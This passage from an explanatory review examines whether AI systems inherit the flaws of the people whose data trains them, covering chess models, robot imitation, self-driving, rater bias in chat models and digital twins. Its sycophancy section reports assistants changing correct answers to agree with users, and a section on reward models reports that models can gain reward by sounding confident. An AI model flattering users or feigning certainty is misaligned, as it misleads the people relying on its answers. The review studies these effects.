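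The loss used in training doesn't have this defect, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the player's own. The personal models of 2022 also beat the general one on a version of this measure, so their advantage doesn't just result from counting matches. Nobody should expect accuracy near 100%, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate general model before Dziwniel and Lu's. That model predicts 57.1% of moves, and its accuracy for weak players levels off at around 50% because their play is so inconsistent.

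Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, propose comparing overall patterns of play instead. They modelled 16 leading players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Letting the models look ahead before moving lowered their accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought their overall patterns of play closer to the players'. To measure this, the researchers sorted moves into 225 groups of similar ones and compared how often the player and the model chose from each group. The difference, which is 0 for identical patterns, fell from 0.141 to 0.101 with look-ahead. Two samples of the same player's real games differed by 0.046.

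They warn that looking ahead may simply have evened out the pattern, which would lower the measure without making the style more faithful. The measure also can't establish whether a model inherits its player's flaws, because the model could choose from the 225 groups in the right proportions and still blunder in quite different positions from the player.

The tests so far also start each prediction from a position that a person reached. When a model plays a whole game, its own earlier moves affect the positions it faces. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, came closer to testing this kind of play with models of eight grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The models were trained only on games against players outside the group. Hanna then had each pair of models play 10,000 games and compared these with 1,609 real games between the same people.

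The comparison used total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For openings, the distance was 0.55 when a general model of elite play took both sides, and 0.44 when the better kind of personal model did. There were only 25 to 131 real games per pair, and Hanna estimates that samples that small would produce a distance of about 0.32 even if the models were perfect. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match. The same models matched the real wins, draws and losses no better than the general model did, though a different kind of personal model did slightly better.

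This is decent evidence that some personal habits carry over into whole games. It is no evidence about blunders, because the way the models choose their moves suppresses them. At each turn the program takes the five likeliest moves and multiplies the probability of each by

exp(−2*c*)

where *c* is how many pawns' worth the move loses, according to Stockfish, compared with the best of the five. A move that loses one pawn's worth keeps about 14% of its weight, and one that loses two keeps less than 2%. Hanna added this step because the underlying model had also learned from much weaker players. A low temperature would remove many blunders too, as it did for the chess models described earlier. A personal model can therefore contain a player's mistakes without making them, depending on how the developer has it choose.

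### Errors that come from the copying

A model trained on recorded actions can fail in ways that have nothing to do with the faults of the person recorded. Suppose a robot arm follows a path that a skilled operator demonstrated, and at each step has a 1% chance of slipping slightly off it. The recordings show how to act on the path but not how to return to it, so the model's next predictions are less reliable and can take the arm further away. Engineers call this compounding error. Over 100 steps, a model that always recovered at once would spend an average of one step off the path, while a model that never recovered would spend about 37. A very good operator can make the problem worse, because someone who never strays leaves no examples of how to recover.

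Compounding error does not explain all the odd behavior of robots trained to copy people. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tried to find out which features of human demonstrations cause this behavior. Real operators can't easily repeat a task thousands of times with only one habit changed, so Park and Levine wrote programs that moved a simulated arm in a human-like way. The programs kept to narrow paths, as people do, instead of adding random jitter. Each movement depended on the ones before it, and the programs varied how they solved a task, for example by grasping an object from different angles. Models trained on these demonstrations showed several oddities that engineers had reported with human data but that earlier artificial data had not consistently reproduced.

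In one test, a model that chose actions one at a time from the current state almost always failed, even with unlimited demonstrations. A model that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. One likely reason is that people follow plans. An operator who has decided to grasp a block from the left continues from the left, but a model that receives only the current scene may switch sides halfway. When Park and Levine made their programs replan at every step, the gap between the two models shrank but did not close, so they think compounding error also contributes.

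In these experiments, giving the model a record of recent states made it better at predicting the demonstrations but worse at the task, even though such a record should help it stick to a plan. This may be because each action usually resembles the one before, so the model learns to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the scene. In robotics, as in chess, a model that predicts a person's actions well may still perform poorly when it acts.

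Park and Levine also found that success often kept rising after a model had begun to overfit, meaning that it was memorising its examples. They tentatively suggest that memorising keeps the robot close to a path that a demonstrator took, which protects it from compounding error. If they are right, developers face a trade-off, because a model that follows particular demonstrations closely is also likely to keep their quirks. Because the demonstrators were programs, the experiments show how human-like features can affect a model, but not how strongly each one matters with real operators.

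### Clumsy operators and slow ones

Operators differ in skill, and the models trained on their demonstrations reflect the difference. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from six people of varying skill who remotely controlled a simulated robot arm. They sorted the six into worse, adequate and better pairs. Models trained on the better operators' demonstrations generally succeeded more often than models trained on the same number from the worse operators. This collection, known as robomimic, became a standard test in the field.

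Lower success doesn't prove that a robot has copied particular mistakes. Clumsy demonstrations are usually less consistent too, and a model may fail because it can't find a clear pattern in them. Separating the two explanations would require a test like the one the chess researchers ran, to check whether each robot fails in the way its own operator did.

Models can also copy slowness, which is a simpler case. People move more slowly through a remote control than with their own hands, and they stop to check the camera view or think about the next grasp. Behavioural cloning trains the model to reproduce these pauses like any other action. The model can even pause for longer than the operator did. An operator starts moving again once she has decided what to do, but nothing in the camera image changes at that moment, so the model has no cue to move. As with the chess clock, the recording contains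 the behaviour without its cause. Codevilla and colleagues described a related "inertia problem" in self-driving cars in 2019. In recordings, a car that is standing still usually remains still a moment later, so a model that stops the car may fail to set off again.

Developers can remove some of the slowness from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, used a first model to find the parts of a demonstration where its predicted actions varied widely, which they took as a sign that precision mattered little. They sped those parts up more than the delicate ones and trained a new model on the faster demonstrations. Robots using the new model worked up to three times as fast without losing accuracy.

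In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced a model called π\*0.6. It first learns from demonstrations, then practises on real robots while people step in to correct it. A second model estimates how many steps remain until the task is done, and the developers use these estimates to label each action in training as better or worse than expected. A pause therefore counts against a human operator even if he finished the task. When the robot is at work, the developers include the "better" label in the model's input so that it produces actions of that kind. The company tested the method on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, it reported more than twice as many completions per hour and about half as many failures.

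These results suggest that an operator's slowness is one of the easier flaws to remove, because anyone can time the task and see whether the box is finished. The improvement in π\*0.6 also came from practice and corrections, which plain behavioural cloning lacks.

### Drivers who roll through stop signs

Most drivers share some illegal habits. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson describes how Tesla began to replace hand-written driving rules with a model trained on video from its customers' cars. Tesla used only some customers' driving. Employees in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for driving one would expect from a five-star Uber driver.

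Grading of this kind can remove reckless drivers, but it works less well on habits that good drivers share. Isaacson notes that few people come to a complete stop at a stop sign. Most slow down, look and roll on. A model that always took the most likely action would roll through nearly every time. To get full stops, a developer has to collect the rare examples, give them more weight in training or add a rule that overrides the model.

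In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Tesla had programmed that feature on purpose, with conditions such as no pedestrians or moving cars nearby. The engineers were therefore willing to allow a common human habit, but the recall isn't evidence that a model had picked the habit up from recordings.

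In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or moved into the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and the reports would be weak evidence of imitation even if confirmed. Most drivers stop at red lights, so a car that runs one has more probably misread the scene than copied its demonstrators. Rolling stops would make a better test. If a developer trained one model on drivers who stop fully and another on drivers who don't, and each model behaved like its own group at junctions new to both, the habit would have to come from the drivers.

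## Do chat models take on the views and tastes of the people who rate them?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained some chat models on ratings by women and others on ratings by men. They made the same comparison between liberal and conservative raters, and between White and Black raters. In each case, the two sets of models behaved slightly differently.

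### One model for each group of raters

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read five exchanges between a user and a chatbot that touched on gender. They rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (whether the reply recognised the user's feelings), for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a small model without safety training, so some were crude or hostile.

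For each group, the researchers fine-tuned seven open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the higher-rated one more likely relative to the lower-rated one, without a separate reward model. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then scored new answers from each trained model. The table gives those scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Groups compared | Quality | First group's odds of giving a higher rating | Models trained on the first group |
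|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 3.4 points higher |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 5.0 points lower |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 4.7 points lower |

The differences in ratings come from the extended version of the paper (2025), which compares people who are alike in age, country and the other recorded traits. They are differences in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. For example, if a woman has a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a similar man has about a 45% chance.

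In all three rows, the group that gave the replies better marks ended up with the lower-scoring models. Leniency alone doesn't necessarily explain this, because DPO uses only the order of two answers, and adding a point to every reply doesn't change their order. Leniency could matter if the training pairs combined ratings by different people, or if generous raters gave both replies top marks, leaving no preference for the model to learn. The groups may also have disagreed about which replies were better, with GPT-4o mini's ratings closer to those of women, liberals and White participants. Two experts checked GPT-4o mini on 50 answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time, but that check is too coarse to verify a difference of five points.

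The effects were narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

These results also rest on few people. Only 138 participants were Black, so the ethnic comparison used at most about 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each side. The results were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings, so we can't infer from their agreement that a different 138 people would have had the same effect. Training models on two randomly chosen groups of raters would show how large a gap arises by chance. The models were small, too, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and two of them did no better than guessing on a standard test of general knowledge. The experiment shows that a group's ratings can shift a model, but the shift could be much larger or smaller in a commercial assistant.

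### What to do with dissent

People within each group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so the view attributed to any one group, such as women, was an average of widely scattered opinions.

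The researchers also tried five ways of combining the ratings that different people gave to the same reply, this time using all the participants.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 points |
| The average for each reply | 22.9 points |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | 14.6 points |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 points |

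Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies. But averaging, which leaves one rating per reply just as majority voting does, worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

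Majority voting was at a disadvantage here because each reply had about three raters choosing among five options, so often no option had a majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which made the method much like picking one person's rating, and the two methods had similar results. Majority voting might have done better with more raters or fewer options, but it would still have discarded the dissenting votes.

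In this experiment, the developers' technical decisions influenced the model more than the sex of the raters did. Whether they kept every rating or used the majority vote changed toxicity by 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. The training method had a larger effect. On a dataset combining toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 2.0.

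### How little a rater's group explains

If members of a group disagree so much, knowing a person's group should not help much in predicting their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 148,000 ratings by 2,614 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict how a particular person would rate a text for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness. One version received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

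On new texts rated by people already in the training data, the demographic details helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Using both worked no better than using the ID number alone. For people not in the training data, the details barely improved on the text alone.

Even the small benefit came mainly from the model learning the habits of particular people, as the personal chess models did. It was largest for raters with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Pacific Islander man in his late forties with a high-school education, whose description was enough to identify him. There was no consistent benefit for common combinations, such as White women under 25 with a college degree.

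These results are compatible with the differences Ali and colleagues found. If women call a reply toxic 50% of the time and men 45%, knowing a rater's sex barely helps predict how that person will rate a given reply. But a model trained on enough ratings can still learn each group's average, and these differ by five percentage points. An ordinary chat model also receives no rater ID numbers, so it cannot separate one rater's habits from another's.

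Other researchers have asked which groups finished models agree with. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human raters on five collections of offensive or hateful posts, with about 220,000 ratings. The models were closer to women's ratings in four collections and to men's in the fifth. The only difference that appeared in all five was that the models agreed less with Black raters than with White ones.

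Alipour and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model would give a post the same rating as a given human rater. Their measure of fit is 0 when the information doesn't help and 1 when it allows perfect prediction. The fit was 0.015 when they used only the rater's gender and ethnicity and the collection the post came from. It rose to 0.213 when they added the rating itself, how much people disagreed about the post, how easily the rater took offence and how closely the rater matched others in the same group.

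Such factors can look like bias. If one group receives more of the ambiguous posts, a model will agree with that group less often, even if it treats every post the same way. But these factors did not explain the gap between Black and White raters, which grew somewhat after the adjustment. This gap complicates Ali and colleagues' result because their grader, GPT-4o mini, was one of the three models that had it. If GPT-4o mini leans similarly when judging emotional awareness, it may have marked models down for learning what Black participants preferred.

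Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) are more reassuring. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, they conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models to label data. How much the human raters disagreed with each other predicted a model's agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did. Even in the most uneven cases, the estimated chance of agreement stayed between 46% and 55%.

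That conclusion may depend on how they grouped the raters. On one collection that both teams used, Brown and colleagues found that the models agreed less often with White raters than with everyone else, while Alipour and colleagues found the models much closer to White raters than to Black ones. Brown and colleagues had put all non-White raters into one group. GPT-4o mini was about as close to Asian raters as to White ones on that collection, so combining Asian and Black raters could hide a gap between Black and White raters. The teams also measured agreement differently.

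Neither team trained the models on those raters, so their results show whom the models resemble but can't show that the models inherited anything. A small test of inheritance found no effect on opinions. It used four copies of a very small model, each fine-tuned on about 600 preferences from raters in one country (the US, Britain, Chile or Mexico) in uncontroversial conversations. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, including their use of colons and question marks, but no copy was reliably closest to public opinion in its own raters' country. The test could have missed a weak effect because it used so few preferences and such a small model.

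### A taste for agreement

Averaging many people's ratings can't remove a taste that nearly all of them share. The best-studied example is a preference for answers that agree with the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading assistants of the time and found that all of them changed their answers to suit the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To find out why, the researchers examined about 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two answers. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, after allowing for other features such as truthfulness.

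In the same comparisons, people also favoured truthful answers. But when they chose between a correct answer and a well-written one that endorsed a user's misconception, they sometimes picked the misconception, especially on harder questions. A rater who doesn't know the right answer has to rely on how convincing each one sounds.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the paper by Shapira and colleagues discussed earlier, gives a condition for when training makes this worse. It compares the answers a model would already give to a user who holds a false belief. If the answers that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't, light training on that reward will make the model endorse the belief more often, and if they earn a lower one, less often. A developer can therefore check for this risk before training by scoring a sample of the model's own answers.

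In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become conspicuously flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The raters here were ChatGPT's users, so using a larger and more varied group of raters does not protect against a taste that most of them share.

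### Familiar phrasing and favourite words

Raters also seem to prefer text that reads the way they expect. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), and propose that a rater's reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* has two parts:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α × log π_ref(*y* | *x*)

The first part is the answer's real quality. The second is larger for answers to which the original model, π_ref, assigns a higher probability, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they compared the helpfulness ratings within nearly 7,000 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The more predictable answer in each pair tended to get the better rating. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure predictability.

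Putting this reward into the RLHF formula given earlier produces

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β)

where β, as before, sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Among equally good answers, the bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a model opens a story in one of two equally good ways, 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the trained model uses the more common opening 92% of the time. This may be one reason why chat models give such similar stories and jokes when asked repeatedly.

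The estimate does not prove that raters were wrong to prefer familiar text, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable. Training on any reward also tends to narrow a model's range, whether or not raters prefer familiar text. Typicality bias adds a push toward familiar text on almost every prompt, including those where the user wants variety.

Word choice is a more visible case. After ChatGPT appeared, "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words that probably became more common because of language models. They found no good evidence that the models' design or training text was responsible. Comparisons of models before and after later training were consistent with human feedback playing a part, though people seemed to react differently to "delve"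 than to the other words.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the rating process by asking participants to choose between versions of a text with and without words that a trained model overused. Participants tended to choose the versions with those words. If training amplifies that preference, no single rater will notice, because a word that seems elegant in one answer becomes irritating only when it appears in thousands of them.

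A popular but unconfirmed explanation for chat models' frequent use of "delve" is that many raters live in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English uses the word more often. Juzek and Ward raise the possibility that raters and users have different expectations about vocabulary. Developers rarely publish who rated which answers, so outsiders can't check whether raters from one country were responsible.

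### Sounding certain

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked models to answer in a more or less assertive tone and had both crowdworkers and more careful expert raters look for mistakes. The crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. This is worse than if raters merely liked confidence, because it also weakens the penalty for being wrong. The paper includes early evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

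Reward models learn a similar preference. Leng and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) added statements of high or low confidence to answers and found that reward models tended to give higher scores to the confident ones, whether or not the answers were good. A language model trained on such a reward can raise its score by expressing certainty, which is easier than finding the right answer.

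Overconfidence has other causes, though. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model gave its answers on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after the later stages. Raters' taste for a confident tone can't explain all of this increase, since the test measured probabilities and not tone. Training on rewards concentrates probability on the best-scoring answer even if raters don't care about tone.

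### Would other raters have made a different model?

OpenAI partly tested this with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also divided their training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

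The drop of about three points roughly measures how much the reward models had learned about particular people. Most of what they had learned applied equally well to others, as one would expect from pooling about 40 people's choices without recording who made them.

But the test can't reveal a flaw that both groups share, such as a liking for flattery. The second group came from the same suppliers as the first, although it had not taken the screening test that the first group passed. A fairer test of shared flaws would use judges who differ from the raters in the relevant way, such as specialists who can recognise an error even when it is stated confidently.

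### What was there before the ratings

A model can also have a bias before anyone rates it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets of instructions with example answers, then tested the four resulting models for about 30 biases known from human psychology. Models that shared a pretrained starting point were more alike in their biases than models that shared a fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining.

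The fine-tuning here used demonstrations, not ratings, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about raters. The two starting models also differed in both their design and the text they had learned from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Among the ten reward models studied, those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and relationships. The difference appeared even when the raters' choices and the training procedure were identical, and it persisted when the researchers varied the source and number of those choices.

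So two developers could hire the same raters, ask them the same questions and still get reward models with different values. The raters compare only a limited number of answers, and when their choices don't settle a question, the reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found something similar for racial bias. They gave models the same sentence in African American English and in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with various traits. The score for each trait is an average over many sentence pairs:

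Association = average of log [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. Before any preference training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. The researchers then trained it with DPO on a large set of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The scores rose by an average of 0.175, and the rise was similar for almost every trait (standard deviation 0.031), so the pattern survived. Two other training methods did not remove it either. Mistral, another open model, started with a different pattern and kept that one after the same DPO training.

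Bias that the researchers measured by naming a race outright was easier to change. This makes sense if raters mostly object to what they can read in a single answer, since someone comparing two answers can't see that the model would have described the speaker differently had he used another dialect. Barnhart and colleagues translated about 75,000 preference examples into African American English and trained on those. The overall pattern remained, perhaps because the translated examples still didn't compare the dialects, so raters' choices couldn't correct a difference in how the model treated them.

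Reward models trained in different ways can also have similar leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared the opinions favoured by seven open reward models with those of dozens of social groups in American surveys. Some models matched people much better overall than others did, but they tended to rank the groups similarly by closeness of match, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. At least two of the seven were trained partly on judgements by GPT-4, so a single pool of human raters is unlikely to explain the resemblance. It might instead come from similar pretraining text, or from raters having similar answers to choose from.

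This matters for audits that treat unequal agreement as a sign that the raters are unrepresentative. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agree more with some groups than with others across nine traits, including age, gender and ethnicity. They note that the people who label data are often an uneven sample of the population. It is reasonable to suspect that this contributes to the unequal agreement, but hiring a more representative sample would not remove a leaning that the reward model already had when training began.

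Ratings are more likely to cause habits that raters can see and that training repeatedly rewards, such as agreement, a confident tone and certain words. Even then, the raters may not have introduced the habit. RLHF can make a rare habit common, but it can't reinforce one the model never shows. Sharma and colleagues found that their model already flattered users before reinforcement learning began. As they selected answers more strongly for reward, some forms of flattery increased and others decreased.

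Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, blame the raters more directly. They argue that developers have aligned models with people who have unconscious biases, and that this training teaches a model to state an unbiased answer while the biased association still affects its decisions. Barnhart and colleagues' results support the second claim, at least for the small models they tested, but provide no evidence that the association came from raters. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also want companies to give outside researchers copies of their models from successive stages of training. A copy saved just before training on ratings began would be especially useful, because any bias it already had could not have come from the raters.

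## Do digital twins of real people share their irrational choices?

Most digital twins are chat models with a prompt about one person, so they start with whatever biases they acquired from pretraining and human raters. Developers hope the personal information will outweigh these biases. Psychologists have many tests on which people reliably make a particular mistake, and several research teams have used them to check whether a twin makes the same mistakes as the person it imitates.

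### Five hundred answers in a prompt

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans over four sessions, for an average of 2.4 hours per person. Its 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences such as patience and appetite for risk. The survey included 16 classic experiments on biases and a test of whether participants would buy each of 40 products at various prices.

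To build a twin, the researchers turned one person's answers into text that listed each question, the options and the person's choice. They put this text into a model's prompt and told the model to answer new questions as that person would. They left the bias experiments and the product questions out of the text so they could test the twin on them.

Participants answered the test questions a second time at least two weeks later. An answer scored 100% if it matched the person's original answer and 0% if it was as far away as the scale allowed. Twins based on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 71.7%, the participants' second answers averaged 81.7%, and random answers averaged 59.2%. The twins were therefore 88% as accurate as the participants, but random answers were 72% as accurate. The twins' gain over random answers was a little over half the participants' gain.

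### New studies with the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. The outcomes included willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin's prompt now contained all of the participant's earlier answers, including those to the bias experiments, and was about 128,000 characters long.

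| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over guessing required no information about the person, because the model could already predict roughly how people answer such questions. The correlation instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The 500 answers raised this correlation, but at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

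People are not perfectly consistent, so no twin could reach a correlation of 1. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of the shortfall this explains. Using the questions that Toubia and colleagues had asked twice, they divided each answer into four parts:

Answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise

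Someone who gives high marks to almost everything has a high general tendency. If she gives one policy a low mark, and does so again a month later, that low mark is a particular response. Noise is whatever changes between the two occasions. General tendencies made up 6.4% of the variation around the average answers, particular responses made up 54.8%, and noise made up 38.8%.

Most of the differences between people are therefore stable but specific to the question. The twins captured about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular responses. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the particular responses, which means that much of what the twins missed was predictable.

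### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which twins distort their owners' behaviour. One is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to their owners'. They were closer still to the answers of a model that had only the demographic facts, which the researchers interpret as stereotyping. Another distortion is representation bias, as twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

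The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. The twins were more likely than the people they imitated to call others fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.

The last distortion, hyper-rationality, bears most directly on inherited flaws. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when their owners didn't. They also did not show two well-known shopping biases. In the attraction effect, a product becomes more popular when the seller adds a clearly worse version of it, and in the compromise effect, people favour the middle option. The prompts contained evidence of the owners' fallibility from the earlier survey, in which the average participant solved only two of four trick reasoning problems. The twins did not apply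 this evidence to the new tasks.

A twin can also show a bias that it didn't get from the person it imitates. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins did this strongly in a classic test of the effect but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data described the classic test. If so, the twins were reproducing a published result rather than the biases of the people they imitate, and classic tests will overstate how many flaws carry over.

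### Biases that did not carry over

Even on classic tests, Toubia and colleagues' twins fully reproduced only eight of 15 effects. One of the failures came from a test in which people predict a series of random outcomes. If seven cards in ten are red, guessing red every time is right 70% of the time, while guessing red for seven cards and black for three is right only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). About 30% of the participants always chose the more likely outcome, but every twin did.

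Another question offered a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the person but prevented a flu that had a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins. The researchers also mentioned a high or low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Such a number pulls people's estimates towards it, but it had no effect on the twins because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

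Temperature may explain part of this. The researchers ran these twins at 0, where a model gives its most likely answer. A model that knew exactly how often a person guesses red could still choose red every time if that person guesses red for most of the cards. Likewise, if 45% of people refuse a vaccine and the model can't tell which ones, its most likely answer for everybody is to accept. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues also found hyper-rationality at 0.7.

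Toubia and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the vaccine result, which is that the twins trust the medical profession more than people do. That would be an ideological bias, not superior reasoning. The twins also judged a doctor's risky decision favourably whether or not the patient survived, whereas people judged it more harshly when the operation failed.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the bias tests with six other models and the same participants' data. Five of the models reproduced five to seven of 16 effects, and their vaccine refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. All six always chose the more likely outcome in the prediction test.

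DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newer models, did much better, reproducing 11 effects. It was also the only one of the six models that did not reverse the sunk-cost effect, in which people use something more because they have already paid for it. But although it reproduced more of the group's biases, it ranked fourth of the six in overall accuracy at matching individuals.

Which biases appeared also depended heavily on the underlying model. GPT-4.1 mini showed the framing effect, in which people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains, but none of the three DeepSeek models did. Both studies used the same people and the same recorded answers.

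Most of these experiments can't show whether a twin shares the bias of the person it imitates, because each participant sees only one version of the question. The framing effect, for instance, is a difference between the choices of people who read about losses and those of people who read about gains, so a set of twins could show it even if no twin resembled the person it imitates.

Ahn and colleagues' method comes closer to testing individuals. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins captured about a quarter of what was particular to each person's responses. On the 29 other questions, which came from the bias experiments, they captured less than 1%, although the differences particular to each person were nearly as large. Not every unusual answer to these questions is a mistake, but if the twins had inherited individual people's mistakes, the figure should have been higher.

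### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable evidence in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers created each person's digital twin by putting the interview transcript into a model's prompt, then tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

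The widely repeated figure of 85% comes from the original 2024 version of the paper. As Toubia and colleagues explain, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so 85% is not the share of answers the twins got right. A revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table below divides each score by 79.5%, the participants' own score.

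| Source of the answers | Matches with the person's answers | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer already scores 75% on the relative scale, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But the best twins closed two-thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency. They also matched the people they imitated more often (73%) than they matched a model with no personal information (64%), whereas Peng and colleagues found the reverse.

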